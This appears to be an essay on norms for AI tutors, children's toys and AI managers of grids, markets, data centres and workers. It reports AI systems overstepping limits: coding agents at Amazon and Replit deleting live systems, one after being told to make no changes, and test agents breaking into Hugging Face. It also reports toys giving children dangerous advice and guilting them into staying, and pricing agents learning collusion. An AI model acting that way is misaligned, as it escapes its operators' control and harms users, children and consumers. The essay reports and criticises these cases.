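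The fines are small, at up to 100,000 yuan for serious violations, or 200,000 yuan (about $30,000) if they harm someone's life or health, though authorities can also order a provider to stop the service. The rules also don't cover a speaker that only answers questions and reminds someone to take tablets, because it offers no continuing emotional interaction. If Chen Xiulan refused her diabetes medicine, the rules would not specify whether such a speaker should let the matter drop, ask again or call her daughter.

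## Robots and AI systems that teach and mind children

A machine that helps an adult should normally start from what that person wants, but one that teaches or minds a seven-year-old can't, because adults already make many of a child's decisions and a good teacher often refuses what a pupil asks. Such a machine needs norms about when to refuse and which adults it answers to.

### What schools and families use

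Tutors built on language models are by far the most common of these machines. RAND, a US research institute, found in 2025 that about half of American pupils and teachers used AI for school, though much of that use presumably involved ordinary chatbots. Khan Academy, a US non-profit, reported that Khanmigo, its tutor that steers pupils towards an answer without giving it, had more than 700,000 users in the 2024–25 school year. In January 2026, the British government announced plans for AI tutoring that could reach 450,000 disadvantaged pupils a year.

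Classroom robots are much rarer. Researchers have mostly used the small humanoid Nao, whose French maker went into receivership in 2025 before a Chinese company bought it. Talking toys are teddy bears or small robots that run on a language model, and China alone had more than 1,500 AI toy companies by late 2025. Some parents use cameras and sensors to monitor a sleeping baby, but an adult still has to come when the baby cries.

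### What a robot adds to a lesson

In 2018, Tony Belpaeme and colleagues reviewed about a hundred papers on social robots in education. On average, robots improved learning by about 0.7 standard deviations, enough to move an average pupil above three-quarters of the comparison group. But many of the studies were small and short, and they tested narrow tasks such as learning a few words. The reviewers attributed much of the benefit to the robot's physical presence.

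Belpaeme then helped run a larger test of that idea. In the Netherlands, 194 children aged five and six were taught English words over seven lessons, some by a tablet alone and some by a tablet with a Nao robot beside it. Both groups learned more than children who had no such lessons, but adding the robot made no difference, so the results give a school with a limited budget no reason to buy robots as well as tablets.

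### Practising with a chatbot

A chatbot can make practice easier and still leave pupils worse off. In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024) gave AI tutors to nearly a thousand high-school maths pupils (in Turkey, according to Knowledge at Wharton). Some practised with a plain chatbot resembling ChatGPT. Others used a guarded version, which drew on input from teachers and gave hints instead of answers. A control group had only its usual materials, such as the textbook. All then took an exam without AI.

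The plain chatbot raised practice grades by 48% and the guarded one by 127%, but pupils who had used the plain chatbot scored 17% lower in the exam than the control group. These percentages are relative to the control group's grades. If we suppose that the control group averaged 30 points out of 100 both times, the results look like this:

| Group | Practice | Exam without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Usual materials | 30 | 30 |
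| Plain chatbot | 44 | 25 |
| Guarded tutor | 68 | About 30 |

Most pupils with the plain chatbot asked it for the answer, and PsyPost reports that it was right only 51% of the time. These pupils therefore practised less and copied mistakes. The guarded tutor reduced both problems, so the trial can't fully separate their effects. Today's models make far fewer errors in school maths, so pupils have fewer mistakes to copy but also less reason to check an answer.

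The guarded tutor's result is also a little disappointing, because its users did more than twice as well in practice but only about as well in the exam as pupils who had no AI. A company that advertises its pupils' practice scores has therefore shown very little about what they learned. Even Microsoft (2025), which sells AI tools to schools, says in a review of the evidence that schools need something different from industry, where people first valued language models for productivity. A maths teacher has no use for a finished worksheet unless the pupil learned from doing it.

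### Trials of AI tutors in 2025 and 2026

Several newer trials found gains on tests that students took without AI. The LearnLM Team at Google and Eedi tested a maths tutor in five British schools (*AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students*, 2025). A World Bank study used Microsoft Copilot to teach English in Nigeria (*From Chalkboards to Chatbots*). Chung, Zhang and colleagues ran a programming course in ten Taipei high schools (*Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, 2026). Harrison, Khowaja and colleagues evaluated Medly, which marks practice answers in school science (*Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation*, 2026). The largest trial, by Li, Bray and colleagues, was with adults (*Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities*, 2026).

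| Trial | Learners | Comparison | Result without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| LearnLM Team and Eedi | 165 pupils aged 13–15 | Human tutors | 66.2% correct on the next topic, against 60.7% |
| World Bank | Secondary pupils in Edo State; six weeks | No after-school programme | +0.23 standard deviations in English |
| Chung and colleagues | 770 pupils; five months | Same chatbot, fixed order of problems | +0.15 |
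| Harrison and colleagues | 644 pupils; four weeks | Pupils' own revision | +0.33 |
| Li and colleagues | 7,200 university students; full terms | Classes that adopted AI a term later | +0.26 to +0.32 |

The World Bank explains that Nigerian pupils in the AI group attended an after-school programme, so part of their gain may come from the extra lessons. In the British maths trial, human tutors checked every message before a child saw it and changed about a quarter of them, most often because the AI's patient questioning was annoying the pupil. They found only five factual errors in 3,617 messages. The advantage over human tutors was uncertain, with a plausible range from −1.4 to +12.4 percentage points. The trial is good evidence that AI can draft messages for a tutor, but it didn't test what happens when nobody checks them. Google and Eedi also have a commercial interest in the result.

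The science trial began with 929 pupils but lost 33% of the control group and 28% of the Medly group before the final test. Teachers approved the marks and may have known which pupils had used Medly. Harrison and colleagues rightly call their findings preliminary.

All the pupils in Taipei had a chatbot that held back answers until they had made an effort. The experiment tested a program that chose each pupil's next problem:

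1. The program estimates how much the pupil knows, how fast she learns and how far she could get.
2. After each problem, a language model counts her serious attempts and judges her conversation with the chatbot. Asking what a line of code does suggests more learning than asking for the answer.
3. The program updates its estimates, simulates many possible sequences of problems, and sets the first problem from the best sequence.

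Chung and colleagues say the gain could equal six to nine months of schooling by some estimates. That is hard to believe, since the whole course lasted five months and the control group had the same lessons and chatbot. A gain of 0.15 standard deviations would move an average pupil from 50th to about 44th in a group of 100.

In the university trial, instructors designed their own AI tools, and most of them required students to try a problem and explain their reasoning before seeing an answer. But a plain chatbot isn't always harmful to adults. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, let undergraduates use ordinary AI while writing an essay on an unfamiliar topic. Their test scores rose, and a smaller gain remained a week later. The gain lasted for students who used the AI as a tutor and faded for those who had it write for them. Students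 chose how to use the AI, so those who used it as a tutor may simply have been more interested.

These results support an explicit norm that a tutor should not give a full solution until the pupil has made a real attempt. Anyone can check whether a tutor follows this norm by typing "just tell me the answer" a few times. The norm needs an exception for pupils who are completely stuck, because they can learn more from a worked example than from more hints.

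### Whether children believe a machine that is wrong

A tutor's mistakes matter more if children accept them. In *Children conform, adults resist*, Vollmer, Read and colleagues (2018) asked 43 children aged seven to nine which of three lines on a screen matched another line in length. Some children answered alone, while others answered after three Nao robots, which all gave the same wrong answer in 12 of the 18 rounds.

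In those rounds, children who were alone answered correctly 87% of the time, compared with 75% for children with the robots. When these children made a mistake, they chose the robots' line 74% of the time. Each question had two wrong lines, so random mistakes would have matched the robots about half the time. Adults in a similar test followed human companions but not robots.

Vollmer told Bower, a Science News reporter, that children may see a robot as a social character. The children may also have been deferring to the adult in the room, who treated the robots as participants. The experiment took place in one school and had no comparison group of children with human companions, so we can't tell whether robots are more or less persuasive than classmates. Children's own accounts of a robot's influence can also be inaccurate. In *Who will you imitate?*, a school study of a game with a Nao,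 children reported copying the robot more than the video showed, perhaps because they thought this was the right answer.

A tutor is usually alone with a pupil and gives reasons, which may make it more persuasive than a group of robots reciting a wrong answer. In *Persuasion, pride and prejudice* (González-Oliveras, Engwall and Majlesi, 2026), a robot defended a wrong solution to a geometry problem familiar from class. All 22 secondary pupils had already produced evidence for the correct solution. Three gave in at once, eleven gave in after a debate, and eight held out.

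The study is small and had no comparison group, but misleading 14 of 22 pupils who had the evidence in front of them is a bad result. González-Oliveras and colleagues suggest that a robot should show uncertainty when its information is less reliable. That would help with questions the system can identify as difficult, but not when it gives a wrong answer with high confidence. Schools should therefore also teach pupils to check answers by another method, and tutors should praise pupils when they catch a mistake.

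### Safety tests of talking toys

In November 2025, the US consumer group PIRG published tests of several AI toys. A teddy bear called Kumma, which ran on an OpenAI model, told testers where to find knives and how to light a match, and it discussed sexual practices in detail. Some toys acted dismayed when testers wanted to leave. OpenAI cut off Kumma's maker, FoloToy. FoloToy withdrew the bear but soon put it back on sale, saying it had improved its safeguards.

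Common Sense Media, a US group that reviews media for families, published the results of its own tests in January 2026. It judged 27% of the toys' responses unsuitable for children and advised against AI toys for anyone aged five or under. Both groups set out to provoke bad answers, so we can't tell from their results how often a child would hear one in ordinary play. Still, a four-year-old can easily ask where the matches are, and a toy has no good reason to answer.

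Toys can also leak what children say. In the same month, security researchers found that anyone with a Google account could read more than 50,000 transcripts of children's conversations with toys made by the company Bondu. Bondu fixed the flaw quickly, but parents could not have discovered it themselves.

### A child tells a tutor a secret

Suppose ten-year-old Maya is doing fractions at home with her school's AI tutor. She types that her stepfather hurts her brother when their mother is at work, and adds, "Please don't tell anyone."

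Maya wants her brother to be safe, but she wants to control who finds out. If the tutor promises to keep her secret and then breaks that promise, she may never tell anyone else. If it tells her stepfather, he may punish her. Her mother would normally have a strong claim to know and may be the best person to act, but the tutor can't tell whether she already knows and is frightened too. Her stepfather also has a claim, since Maya may have misunderstood what she saw.

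The school has a duty to protect its pupils and staff trained to do so, but the staff can't act on a message they never see. The company that runs the tutor has the message but knows almost nothing about the family. It also has reasons to protect itself, either by reporting everything or by stating in the small print that it monitors nothing.

Rules for human teachers already settle much of this. Official guidance in England tells school staff never to promise a child that they will keep a report of abuse secret, and every school has a safeguarding lead who decides what to do next. In nearly every US state, the law requires teachers to report suspected abuse to the authorities. A tutor that does part of a teacher's job shouldn't offer a secrecy that no teacher could. A workable rule for it might have five steps:

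1. Tell Maya that she was right to speak up, and that it can't keep this secret because someone may be getting hurt.
2. Ask whether anyone is in danger now, and help her contact the emergency services if so. Don't question her further, because leading questions can distort what she later tells an investigator.
3. Send her exact words to the school's safeguarding lead, and tell her who will read them.
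4. Give her the number of a children's helpline.
5. Hide the exchange from any transcript her parents can open until the safeguarding lead decides otherwise.

The last step is easy to forget. Some tutoring products let parents read every conversation, which is usually a sensible protection but could put Maya in danger here. OpenAI's parental controls for ChatGPT can alert parents when a teenager seems to be in acute distress. That suits many cases of self-harm, but an alert about violence at home could go to the person responsible for it.

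The alert should go to a person who can judge it, because software will raise many false alarms. Suppose 100,000 pupils use the tutor, 50 of them disclose real harm in a month, and the software detects 90% of these while wrongly flagging 0.5% of the other pupils:

- correct alerts: 50 × 0.9 = 45
- false alerts: 99,950 × 0.005 ≈ 500

Only about 8% of the alerts would be correct. If every alert sent the police to a family's door, the system would do a lot of harm. But if the alerts went to safeguarding leads instead, and the pupils were spread across a hundred schools, each lead would read five or six messages a month, which is manageable.

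*Unlocking potential in underachieving learners*, a 2026 study of AI mentoring for disadvantaged pupils, lists "clear safety and escalation rules" among the conditions under which AI can support learning. Such rules work only if somebody is available to respond. Maya may write on a Sunday night, so the company or the school has to pay for trained staff outside school hours. If her stepfather had bought the tutor, no school would be involved, and the company would need its own staff who could contact child protection services. A company that can't afford this shouldn't sell a product that encourages children to confide in it.

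Telling children in advance that the tutor can't keep such secrets might stop some of them from speaking, which is a real problem that human teachers face too. But a child who learns the rule only after telling her secret has good reason to feel tricked. The tutor could explain the rule once, when the child first logs in, and mention the helpline as a more private place to talk.

### Attachment and restraint

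Noel and Amanda Sharkey published the best-known criticism of robot childminders in 2010. They worried mainly about parents leaving a small child with a robot for most of the day, rather than for an hour of play. Babies need a carer who notices what they feel and responds to it, and the Sharkeys argued that a robot's poor imitation of this could damage a child's ability to form attachments. An experiment to test this would be unethical, so the argument depends on evidence about neglected children, whose lives usually differ in other ways too.

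The concern also applies to older children who have a machine as a friend. Torras warns that less contact with family and other children could prevent a child from learning to empathise. Human friends get bored or want a turn, while most companion machines are always agreeable. In the collection edited by Loh and Loh, Jacqueline Bellon and Tom Poljanšek ask whether machines should sometimes express frustration. A toy that said "I don't like being shouted at" might teach a child manners, but it would also be claiming a feeling it doesn't have. Saying "Let's stop until you're calmer" would teach much the same lesson without the false claim.

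A child's attachment to a product also gives its maker power over the child. In December 2024, the company behind Moxie, an $800 companion robot for children, ran out of money and announced that the robots would soon stop working because they depended on its servers. Parents had to explain to their children why a robot they saw as a friend would stop talking. Makers of such toys could be required to set aside enough money to keep them running for a year after sales end, which would give families time to prepare.

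The Sharkeys also asked whether a robot should stop a child who is about to run into heavy traffic. It should if it can do so safely, but it should still let her climb a tree because, as Torras points out, children need to take some risks to learn what is dangerous. A toddler can't weigh a warning as a competent adult can, so parents would need to agree on a short list of dangers, such as roads, deep water and fire, that justify holding the child back. For now the list would be theoretical, because no robot on sale can catch a running toddler without a risk of hurting her.

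### Surveillance

Good tutoring software has to observe its pupils closely. The Taipei program worked by recording every message and every edit to a pupil's code. *An ODeL-based teacher professional development framework for teacher-facilitated human–AI collaboration* recommends that teachers review such logs to see how well pupils are thinking, and warns that young pupils may not question what a chatbot tells them. A teacher who reads the logs can catch a pupil's misunderstanding or a wrong answer from the AI.

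Children may stop asking silly questions if they know that somebody is reading their conversations. Torras cites the computer scientist Yorick Wilks, who asked how children would feel if their parents knew what they were doing all the time. A reasonable compromise would be to show teachers and parents which topics a pupil finds hard, let them open the full conversation only for a stated reason, and delete the conversation when the course ends. Regulators can ban a product that ignores such limits. In 2017, Germany banned a talking doll called Cayla as an illegal hidden listening device and told parents to destroy it.

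### Replacing teachers, or providing help where there are none

In a 2016 article on robot teachers, Amanda Sharkey argued against giving a robot full charge of a class, because it can't understand children well enough to decide what deserves praise or discipline. She was more open to robots in limited roles that offer something a human teacher can't. Language models can interpret far more of what a pupil says than the robots of 2016 could, but a tutor on a laptop still doesn't detect two boys bullying a third at the back of the classroom.

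The case for AI tutors is much stronger where children would otherwise get no help. UNESCO estimates that the world needs 44 million more teachers by 2030, and most families everywhere can't afford a private tutor. The Nigerian trial is encouraging because its pupils learned more than classmates who got no extra help.

But each product has to be tested to see whether it is better than no help. In the Turkish trial, the guarded chatbot was no better than a textbook, and the plain one was worse. Teachers or human tutors were still responsible for the pupils in all the school trials, so a government that used the results to justify larger classes would be going well beyond the evidence. It could reasonably use them to offer AI tutoring after school, provided that it tests the pupils without AI at the end of the year.

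### Rules for children that apply now

Existing rules cover parts of this field and leave large gaps.

| Rule | Status | Main requirements |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's principles for users aged 13 to 17 | Company charter, since December 2025 | Models put teenagers' safety ahead of other goals and encourage them to seek support from people they know |
| US children's online privacy rule | Law; revised version fully in effect since April 2026 | Companies need a parent's consent to collect data from under-13s, and separate consent to pass it on for AI training; they can't keep it indefinitely |
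| California's companion chatbot law | Law since January 2026 | Companies must remind known minors every three hours that they are talking to an AI and should take a break, and take steps to prevent sexually explicit content |
| England's safety standards for AI products in schools | Government guidance, first issued in 2025 | Products filter harmful content and alert staff when a pupil may be disclosing abuse |
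| EU toy safety regulation | Adopted in 2025; applies from August 2030 | Makers must consider risks to children's mental health as well as physical dangers |

The privacy rule is the most useful of these for toys, because a regulator can check whether a company asked for consent and deleted its recordings. It doesn't cover what the toy says, though. California's law does, but its duties towards children apply only when the company knows the user is a minor, which gives a careless company a reason not to check users' ages. Its three-hour reminder also comes far too late for a young child, who should be doing something else long before then. China's two-hour reminder is only slightly better.

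A company can act under its own charter faster than lawmakers can pass a law, as OpenAI did when it cut off the maker of Kumma. But a charter covers only products made by that company or its customers, and a toymaker can switch to another supplier. Children can also get around age limits. Anthropic requires users of its Claude app to be adults, so its constitution mainly has to cover children who use the app despite the rule, and the model may have only a spelling mistake and a mention of homework as evidence that a user is a child.

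In Europe, the AI Act already bans systems that exploit children's age to distort their behaviour in seriously harmful ways, and it treats some uses in education as high-risk. The toy regulation will add more specific duties, but not until 2030, when children who get talking toys now will probably have outgrown them.

The English standards help Maya the most because they would have her tutor alert the school. The two American rules in the table don't specify whom the tutor should tell.

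## AI systems that manage power grids, networks, markets and workers

A tutoring program usually deals with one pupil at a time. A program that balances a power grid or directs a fleet of couriers affects thousands or millions of people at once, and most of them never deal with it directly. Managers of this kind all work in a loop:

1. Measure the state of the system, such as how much electricity people are using.
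2. Predict what will happen next.
3. Allocate whatever is scarce, such as power, computing time or deliveries.
4. Act by sending instructions to machines or people.
5. Measure again and correct the last round's mistakes.

A trading program can finish the loop in less than a thousandth of a second, while a program that writes a work rota may take a week. The last step lets a manager recover from bad predictions only if it measures the right things. A delivery app that records speed but not near misses cannot detect that its deadlines are dangerous.

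### Advice, fixed limits and discretion

These programs have different amounts of authority. Some only advise a human operator, who decides what to do. Others act by themselves within limits that people set, such as a maximum temperature. A few choose what kind of action to take, without a list of permitted actions. Most fields now use a mixture of the three.

| Field | Advice | Action within fixed limits | Discretion |
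|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | Forecasts of demand, wind and sunshine | Software adjusts power stations every few seconds | Rare; human operators handle emergencies |
| Cloud computing | AI tools suggest how to repair a fault | Software adds or removes servers as traffic changes | Some companies let AI agents change live systems |
| Financial trading | Models suggest trades to a fund manager | Programs place orders under caps on size and price | Some funds let trained models choose the trades, under a cap on losses |
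| Direction of workers | Software proposes a rota | Apps match couriers to orders | Some apps set pay and suspend accounts with little human review |

Much of this software isn't AI in the modern sense. US grid operators, for example, run a calculation about every five minutes to find the cheapest mix of power stations that won't overload any line. Engineers wrote the equations for this calculation rather than having software learn them from data.

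Software that manages workers, which the OECD calls algorithmic management, is already common. In an OECD survey of more than 6,000 mid-level managers, about 90% of the American firms used at least one such tool, compared with 40% of the Japanese firms, according to MindLounge's *Is the algorithm your boss?* (2026). These figures include simple scheduling programs, so they don't show how many firms let software take over a manager's job. Companies such as Uber and Deliveroo go much further and use algorithms to hire people, assign their tasks, set their pay and fire them, according to Simet and Bacciarelli's *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (2026).

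### Cooling Google's data centres

In 2016, Google and its AI company DeepMind built a system that recommended settings for fans, pumps and other cooling equipment in Google's data centres. Human operators chose which recommendations to follow, and the energy used for cooling fell by about 40%, according to MIT Technology Review's *Google just gave control over data center cooling to an AI* (2018). But operators found it laborious to carry out the recommendations by hand, so in 2018 Google let the system control the equipment directly.

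According to Cooling Post, the system takes readings from thousands of sensors every five minutes. Neural networks predict how different combinations of actions would affect energy use, and the system picks the one predicted to use the least energy without breaking its safety constraints. It sends the instructions to the data centre, where a separate local control system checks them before carrying them out.

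Google's AI for cooling data centres has eight safety mechanisms, according to ITOps Times. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) explains the most important ones. The system discards any action when it has low confidence in the prediction, and the local controller has its own list of limits. Operators can switch the AI off at any time, after which ordinary rules control the cooling. Google also restricted the system to a narrower range of settings than the equipment allows, accepting smaller savings as a result.

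When an AI system directly controlled the cooling in Google's data centers, the energy savings began at 12% and reached about 30% after nine months, according to MacSurfer's *Google just put an AI in charge of keeping its data centers*. These figures come from Google and apply only to cooling. At Google, cooling and other overheads add roughly a tenth to the electricity the computers use, so a 30% cut in cooling energy saves less than 3% of a site's total.

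The design is still the best model in this field for giving an AI system authority, because every limit is explicit and a second system enforces it. It was also an easy case, because Google owns the building, everyone there wants the same thing, and a mistake mostly harms the company itself.

### The flash crash of 2010

Financial markets have many owners with conflicting aims. On 6 May 2010, US share prices fell and recovered so quickly that the event became known as the flash crash. The staffs of two US market regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), reconstructed the crash in *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010).

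Prices were already falling because of the European debt crisis when, at 2:32 p.m., a mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 futures contracts worth about $4.1 billion. The contracts tracked an index of large US companies, so selling them would protect the company if the shares it held lost value. Officials identified the seller as Waddell & Reed, according to a New York Times report that the investment blog Can Turtles Fly reproduces with the regulators' summary.

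The company's selling program aimed to sell 9% of the number of contracts that all traders had exchanged in the previous minute. It ignored price and time. When the same company had made a sale of this size before, it had used human traders as well as programs that considered price and time, and the first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours. This time, the sale took 20 minutes:

1. High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought many of the first contracts. At 2:41 they started selling them again.
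2. They began passing the contracts back and forth. In 14 seconds they traded more than 27,000, but ended up with only about 200 more than they had started with.
3. The selling program responded to the extra trading by selling faster, although few new buyers had arrived.
4. The price fell by more than 5% in about four and a half minutes, and other traders carried the fall over into ordinary shares.

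The third step can reinforce itself. Suppose each contract the program sells leads to *m* contracts of trading in the same minute, as other traders resell it. A minute later, the program sells another 0.09 × *m* contracts because of that trading. If *m* is more than about 11, the program's sales grow every minute, even if other traders are only reselling its contracts.

At 2:45:28, the exchange's safety system stopped trading in the contracts for five seconds, and the price soon began to recover. But by then many firms' programs had stopped trading shares, as designed, because prices had moved too far. Each firm had good reason to pause and check its data. Because so many paused together, some shares had almost no buyers, and people who had placed automatic orders sold at prices as low as one cent. The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades.

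In a statement reproduced by Misunderstood Finance (2010), CME, the exchange where the contracts traded, objected that the fund's sale was legitimate and made up only 1.3% of the day's volume. The low percentage is a weak defence, because much of that volume was the same contracts changing hands repeatedly. But CME was right that the fund hadn't broken any rule.

*The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2010) used records that linked each trade to an account, and concluded that high-frequency traders did not cause the crash but made it worse by taking the last contracts available at each price before slower traders could. It recommended more use of short trading pauses. In 2015, US authorities charged Navinder Sarao, a London trader who had been placing large orders that he meant to cancel, and he pleaded guilty the following year. The selling program was therefore only part of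 the cause, but instructing it to stop if the price fell by, say, 2% in five minutes would probably have reduced the damage.

### AI agents that can change live systems

The selling program followed a fixed rule, but companies now also let AI agents operate their systems. These agents are programs built on language models that can plan and carry out a series of steps. In December 2025, engineers at Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud business, let its coding agent, Kiro, change a live system. According to the Financial Times, as reported by The Decoder, Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment", and customers lost the service for 13 hours. A senior employee told the newspaper that AI tools had been involved in at least two outages, which were "small but entirely foreseeable."

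Amazon replied that the cause was "user error", not AI. It said someone had misconfigured an access role, which could happen with any tool. The interruption affected a service customers use to track their spending, in one of Amazon's 39 regions, and Amazon said it had received no customer inquiries about it. Amazon denied that a second event had affected AWS. It nevertheless introduced mandatory peer review for access to live systems.

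Briefly's *Amazon blames human employees for an AI coding agent's mistake*, an excerpt from a report in The Verge, reports that the coding agent Kiro normally needed two people to approve a change, but that it had the permissions of the engineer using it, which were broader than expected. The cloud-cost consultant Corey Quinn accused Amazon of blaming the human and the journalist. In a passage quoted by jmason.ie (2026), he wrote that a healthy engineering culture would admit that the tool had contributed and explain what changes the company was making.

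The newspaper's sources are unnamed and Amazon's review of the outage is internal, so outsiders can't fully check either account, but the two are mostly compatible. The access error explains how Kiro could delete the environment, but not why it did. An engineer with the same excessive permissions would probably have looked for a smaller repair first. Because an agent's choices are harder to predict, its permissions matter more, and "the same issue could occur with any tool" is a poor reason to give an agent all of its user's rights. It would be better to give each agent its own, narrower permissions and require a second person to approve any irreversible deletion.

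In a similar but less disputed case in July 2025, Replit's coding agent deleted the live database of an entrepreneur, Jason Lemkin, who had told it to make no changes. Lemkin recovered the data. Replit's chief executive called the deletion unacceptable, and the company began to separate live databases from development databases.

Limiting an AI tool to advice reduces the danger but doesn't remove it. In a later post about outages on its shopping site, Amazon said an engineer had followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Groups of agents can also do things their owners never authorised. In July 2026, a large group of AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face.

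### Whose interests the manager serves

Harm from an AI manager is often much harder to notice than a service outage because it is spread over so many people. If a ride-hailing program overcharges 10 million passengers by five cents each, it takes $500,000, but no passenger loses enough to have a good reason to complain. Only someone who can examine all the fares will find the problem.

An AI system that manages shared resources also has to serve many people with competing needs, whereas a nurse can ask her patient what he needs. When electricity is short, keeping the power on in one district means taking it from another. And as in the tragedy of the commons, good decisions by each part can produce a bad result for the whole. This happened when trading firms all paused at once, and when robotaxis all requested help during the San Francisco blackout.

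Suppose a city needs 100 megawatts (MW) for the next hour but has only 70, so the grid's manager has to cut 30 MW. The cost of an outage differs between users, and the manager could follow any of three reasonable rules:

- **Least total cost:** cut the users for whom an outage costs least.
- **Equal shares:** cut everyone by 30%.
- **Hospitals first:** protect the hospital, then cut everyone else by the same percentage.

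| User | Demand | Cost per MW cut | Least total cost | Equal shares | Hospitals first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital | 10 MW | $50,000 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Factory | 40 MW | $8,000 | 0 | 12 | 13.3 |
| Homes in the north | 30 MW | $3,000 | 10 | 9 | 10 |
| Homes in the south | 20 MW | $2,000 | 20 | 6 | 6.7 |
| **Total cost** | | | **$70,000** | **$285,000** | **$150,000** |

Sharing the shortage equally costs four times as much as the cheapest plan and cuts power to the hospital, even though it sounds fair. The cheapest plan leaves every home in the south without power. If the manager estimates costs from what people would pay to avoid an outage, cutting power to the south may appear cheapest only because its residents are poorer. They would then lose power in every shortage. Averaging costs across the south also obscures the danger to anyone there who depends on a breathing machine at home.

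"Hospitals first" costs more than twice as much as the cheapest plan, yet many people would prefer it because it spreads the burden. A fourth rule could protect the hospital and people with medical equipment, then rotate the outages so that no district loses power twice before the others have lost it once. No one can choose among these rules by calculation, so an elected council or a regulator should choose one before the shortage and publish it.

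Real grids complicate all four rules. Operators usually cut whole circuits, so houses on the same circuit as a hospital may keep their power. During the Texas winter storm of February 2021, utilities cut electricity to some natural gas facilities that supplied power stations, because nobody had put those facilities on the list of users to protect. Each cut met the immediate target, but cutting off the gas facilities made the shortage worse.

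### Programs that learn to keep prices high

Pricing software can harm the public even when it does what its owner wants. Suppose two petrol stations each earn $1,000 a day at a high price and $600 a day at a competitive one. If one station undercuts the other, it earns $1,500 that day. If its rival then charges the competitive price for two days before returning to the high one, the station that cut its price first earns $2,700 over the three days, compared with $3,000 if it had kept its price high. Once both stations' programs respond to price cuts in this way, neither station gains by undercutting the other, and drivers pay more.

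Pricing programs can learn to keep prices high without being instructed to. In 2020, Emilio Calvano and colleagues published simulations in which two simple learning programs repeatedly set prices and adjusted them based on the profits they earned. The programs settled on prices well above the competitive level. When the researchers forced one of them to undercut the other, the other cut its price too, and both then gradually returned to the high price. The programs could communicate only through their prices.

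Critics point out that the programs needed hundreds of thousands of rounds to learn this, in a market far simpler than any real one. Language models seem to need much less practice. Sara Fish and colleagues reported in 2024 that pricing agents built on GPT-4 quickly reached high prices in a similar simulation, and that small changes to the wording of the agents' instructions affected how high the prices went.

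Some evidence comes from real markets. Stephanie Assad and colleagues studied German petrol stations after pricing software became widely available in 2017. Where two stations competed, profit margins rose only if both appeared to have adopted the software, and the rise took about a year, which suggests the programs were learning. But the researchers inferred which stations used the software from how often their prices changed, and couldn't observe what the programs were doing.

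Competition law is poorly suited to pricing programs that separately learn to keep prices high, because it generally prohibits agreements to fix prices, and these programs haven't agreed to anything. Authorities have had more success where competitors share a software supplier. In 2025, the US Justice Department reached a proposed settlement with RealPage, which sells rent-setting software to landlords. The settlement would limit the company's use of competing landlords' recent private data. A California law in force since January 2026 covers competitors that use a common pricing algorithm to restrain trade. Neither the settlement nor the law would clearly apply to two petrol stations that use different software.

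Regulators could require large companies to test their pricing programs in a simulated market. If a program regularly punishes a rival for a discount and then leads prices back up, the company would have to change it. A ban on any response to a rival's price would go too far, since shops compete by matching lower prices. The test would miss some programs that behave differently in real markets, but regulators wouldn't have to prove that anyone made an agreement.

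### Rules for grids, trading and industrial control

Electricity has the strictest explicit norms. Reliability standards are mandatory for the main US grid, and companies that break them can be fined more than $1 million a day. The standards require operators to correct the most dangerous overloads within 30 minutes and to plan emergency power cuts that avoid critical users as far as possible. After the Texas storm, the standards were extended to critical gas facilities. They apply to the company whatever software it uses, including AI systems.

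In trading, the first new rule after the flash crash was a five-minute pause in a large company's shares if their price had moved 10% in five minutes. Exchanges later replaced it with price bands that block trades too far from recent prices. The newer system can also pause trading, and on one turbulent morning in August 2015 it did so nearly 1,300 times, which made it hard for traders to work out what some funds were worth.

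Since 2011, US brokers have had to check orders automatically before they reach an exchange. Knight Capital, a trading firm, still lost more than $460 million in 45 minutes in 2012, when faulty software sent millions of unintended orders. The SEC found Knight's controls inadequate and fined it $12 million. The rule was explicit, but nobody had made sure the firm was following it. EU rules also require trading firms to test their algorithms and be able to cancel all their outstanding orders at once.

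The norms for AI in industrial control are mostly voluntary guidance. In December 2025, the US cybersecurity agency CISA and partner agencies in several countries published principles for operators of power stations, water systems and factories. They advise operators to keep a human responsible for decisions, to have a safe fallback, and not to let language models make safety decisions. Google's AI system for cooling data centers already had the first two safeguards in 2018. The advice is sensible, but operators that ignore it face no penalty unless another rule applies.

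### Rules for software that manages workers

A courier has more at stake than most people affected by AI managers, because the same program can decide her pay and end her job. Human Rights Watch (2026), in a call for EU governments to protect gig workers, cites a French survey of more than 1,000 food delivery workers in Paris and Bordeaux, which found that they worked an average of 63 hours a week and earned less than €4 an hour after expenses. Workers in other countries told Human Rights Watch that ratings and bonuses pushed them to accept unsafe orders. Software contributes to these conditions by letting a company apply constant pressure to thousands of people without employing thousands of supervisors, but it isn't the only cause. Companies choose the pay rates, and many couriers have few other jobs open to them.

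The EU's Platform Work Directive, adopted in 2024, has the most detailed rules. Platforms must not fire people by algorithm, and they must explain how their automated systems monitor and evaluate workers. They may not track workers off duty, monitor workers' private conversations, or predict whether workers will join a union. Workers can contest significant decisions and have the right to human review of them, according to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers' status with sweeping new directive*.

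The directive also presumes that a worker is an employee if the platform directs and controls the work. *The EU Platform Work Directive* (The Legal 500, 2026) explains that the facts count for more than the contract, and that these facts include automated monitoring and decisions. A company that wants to treat its couriers as self-employed therefore has a reason to let its software control them less.

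EU countries had until 2 December 2026 to write these rules into national law, but only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia met the deadline, according to Europinione's *Quattro paesi ue hanno implementato legge per proteggere lavoratori piattaforma* (2026). About 43 million people in the EU work through platforms, and most of them still can't fully rely on the directive's protections.

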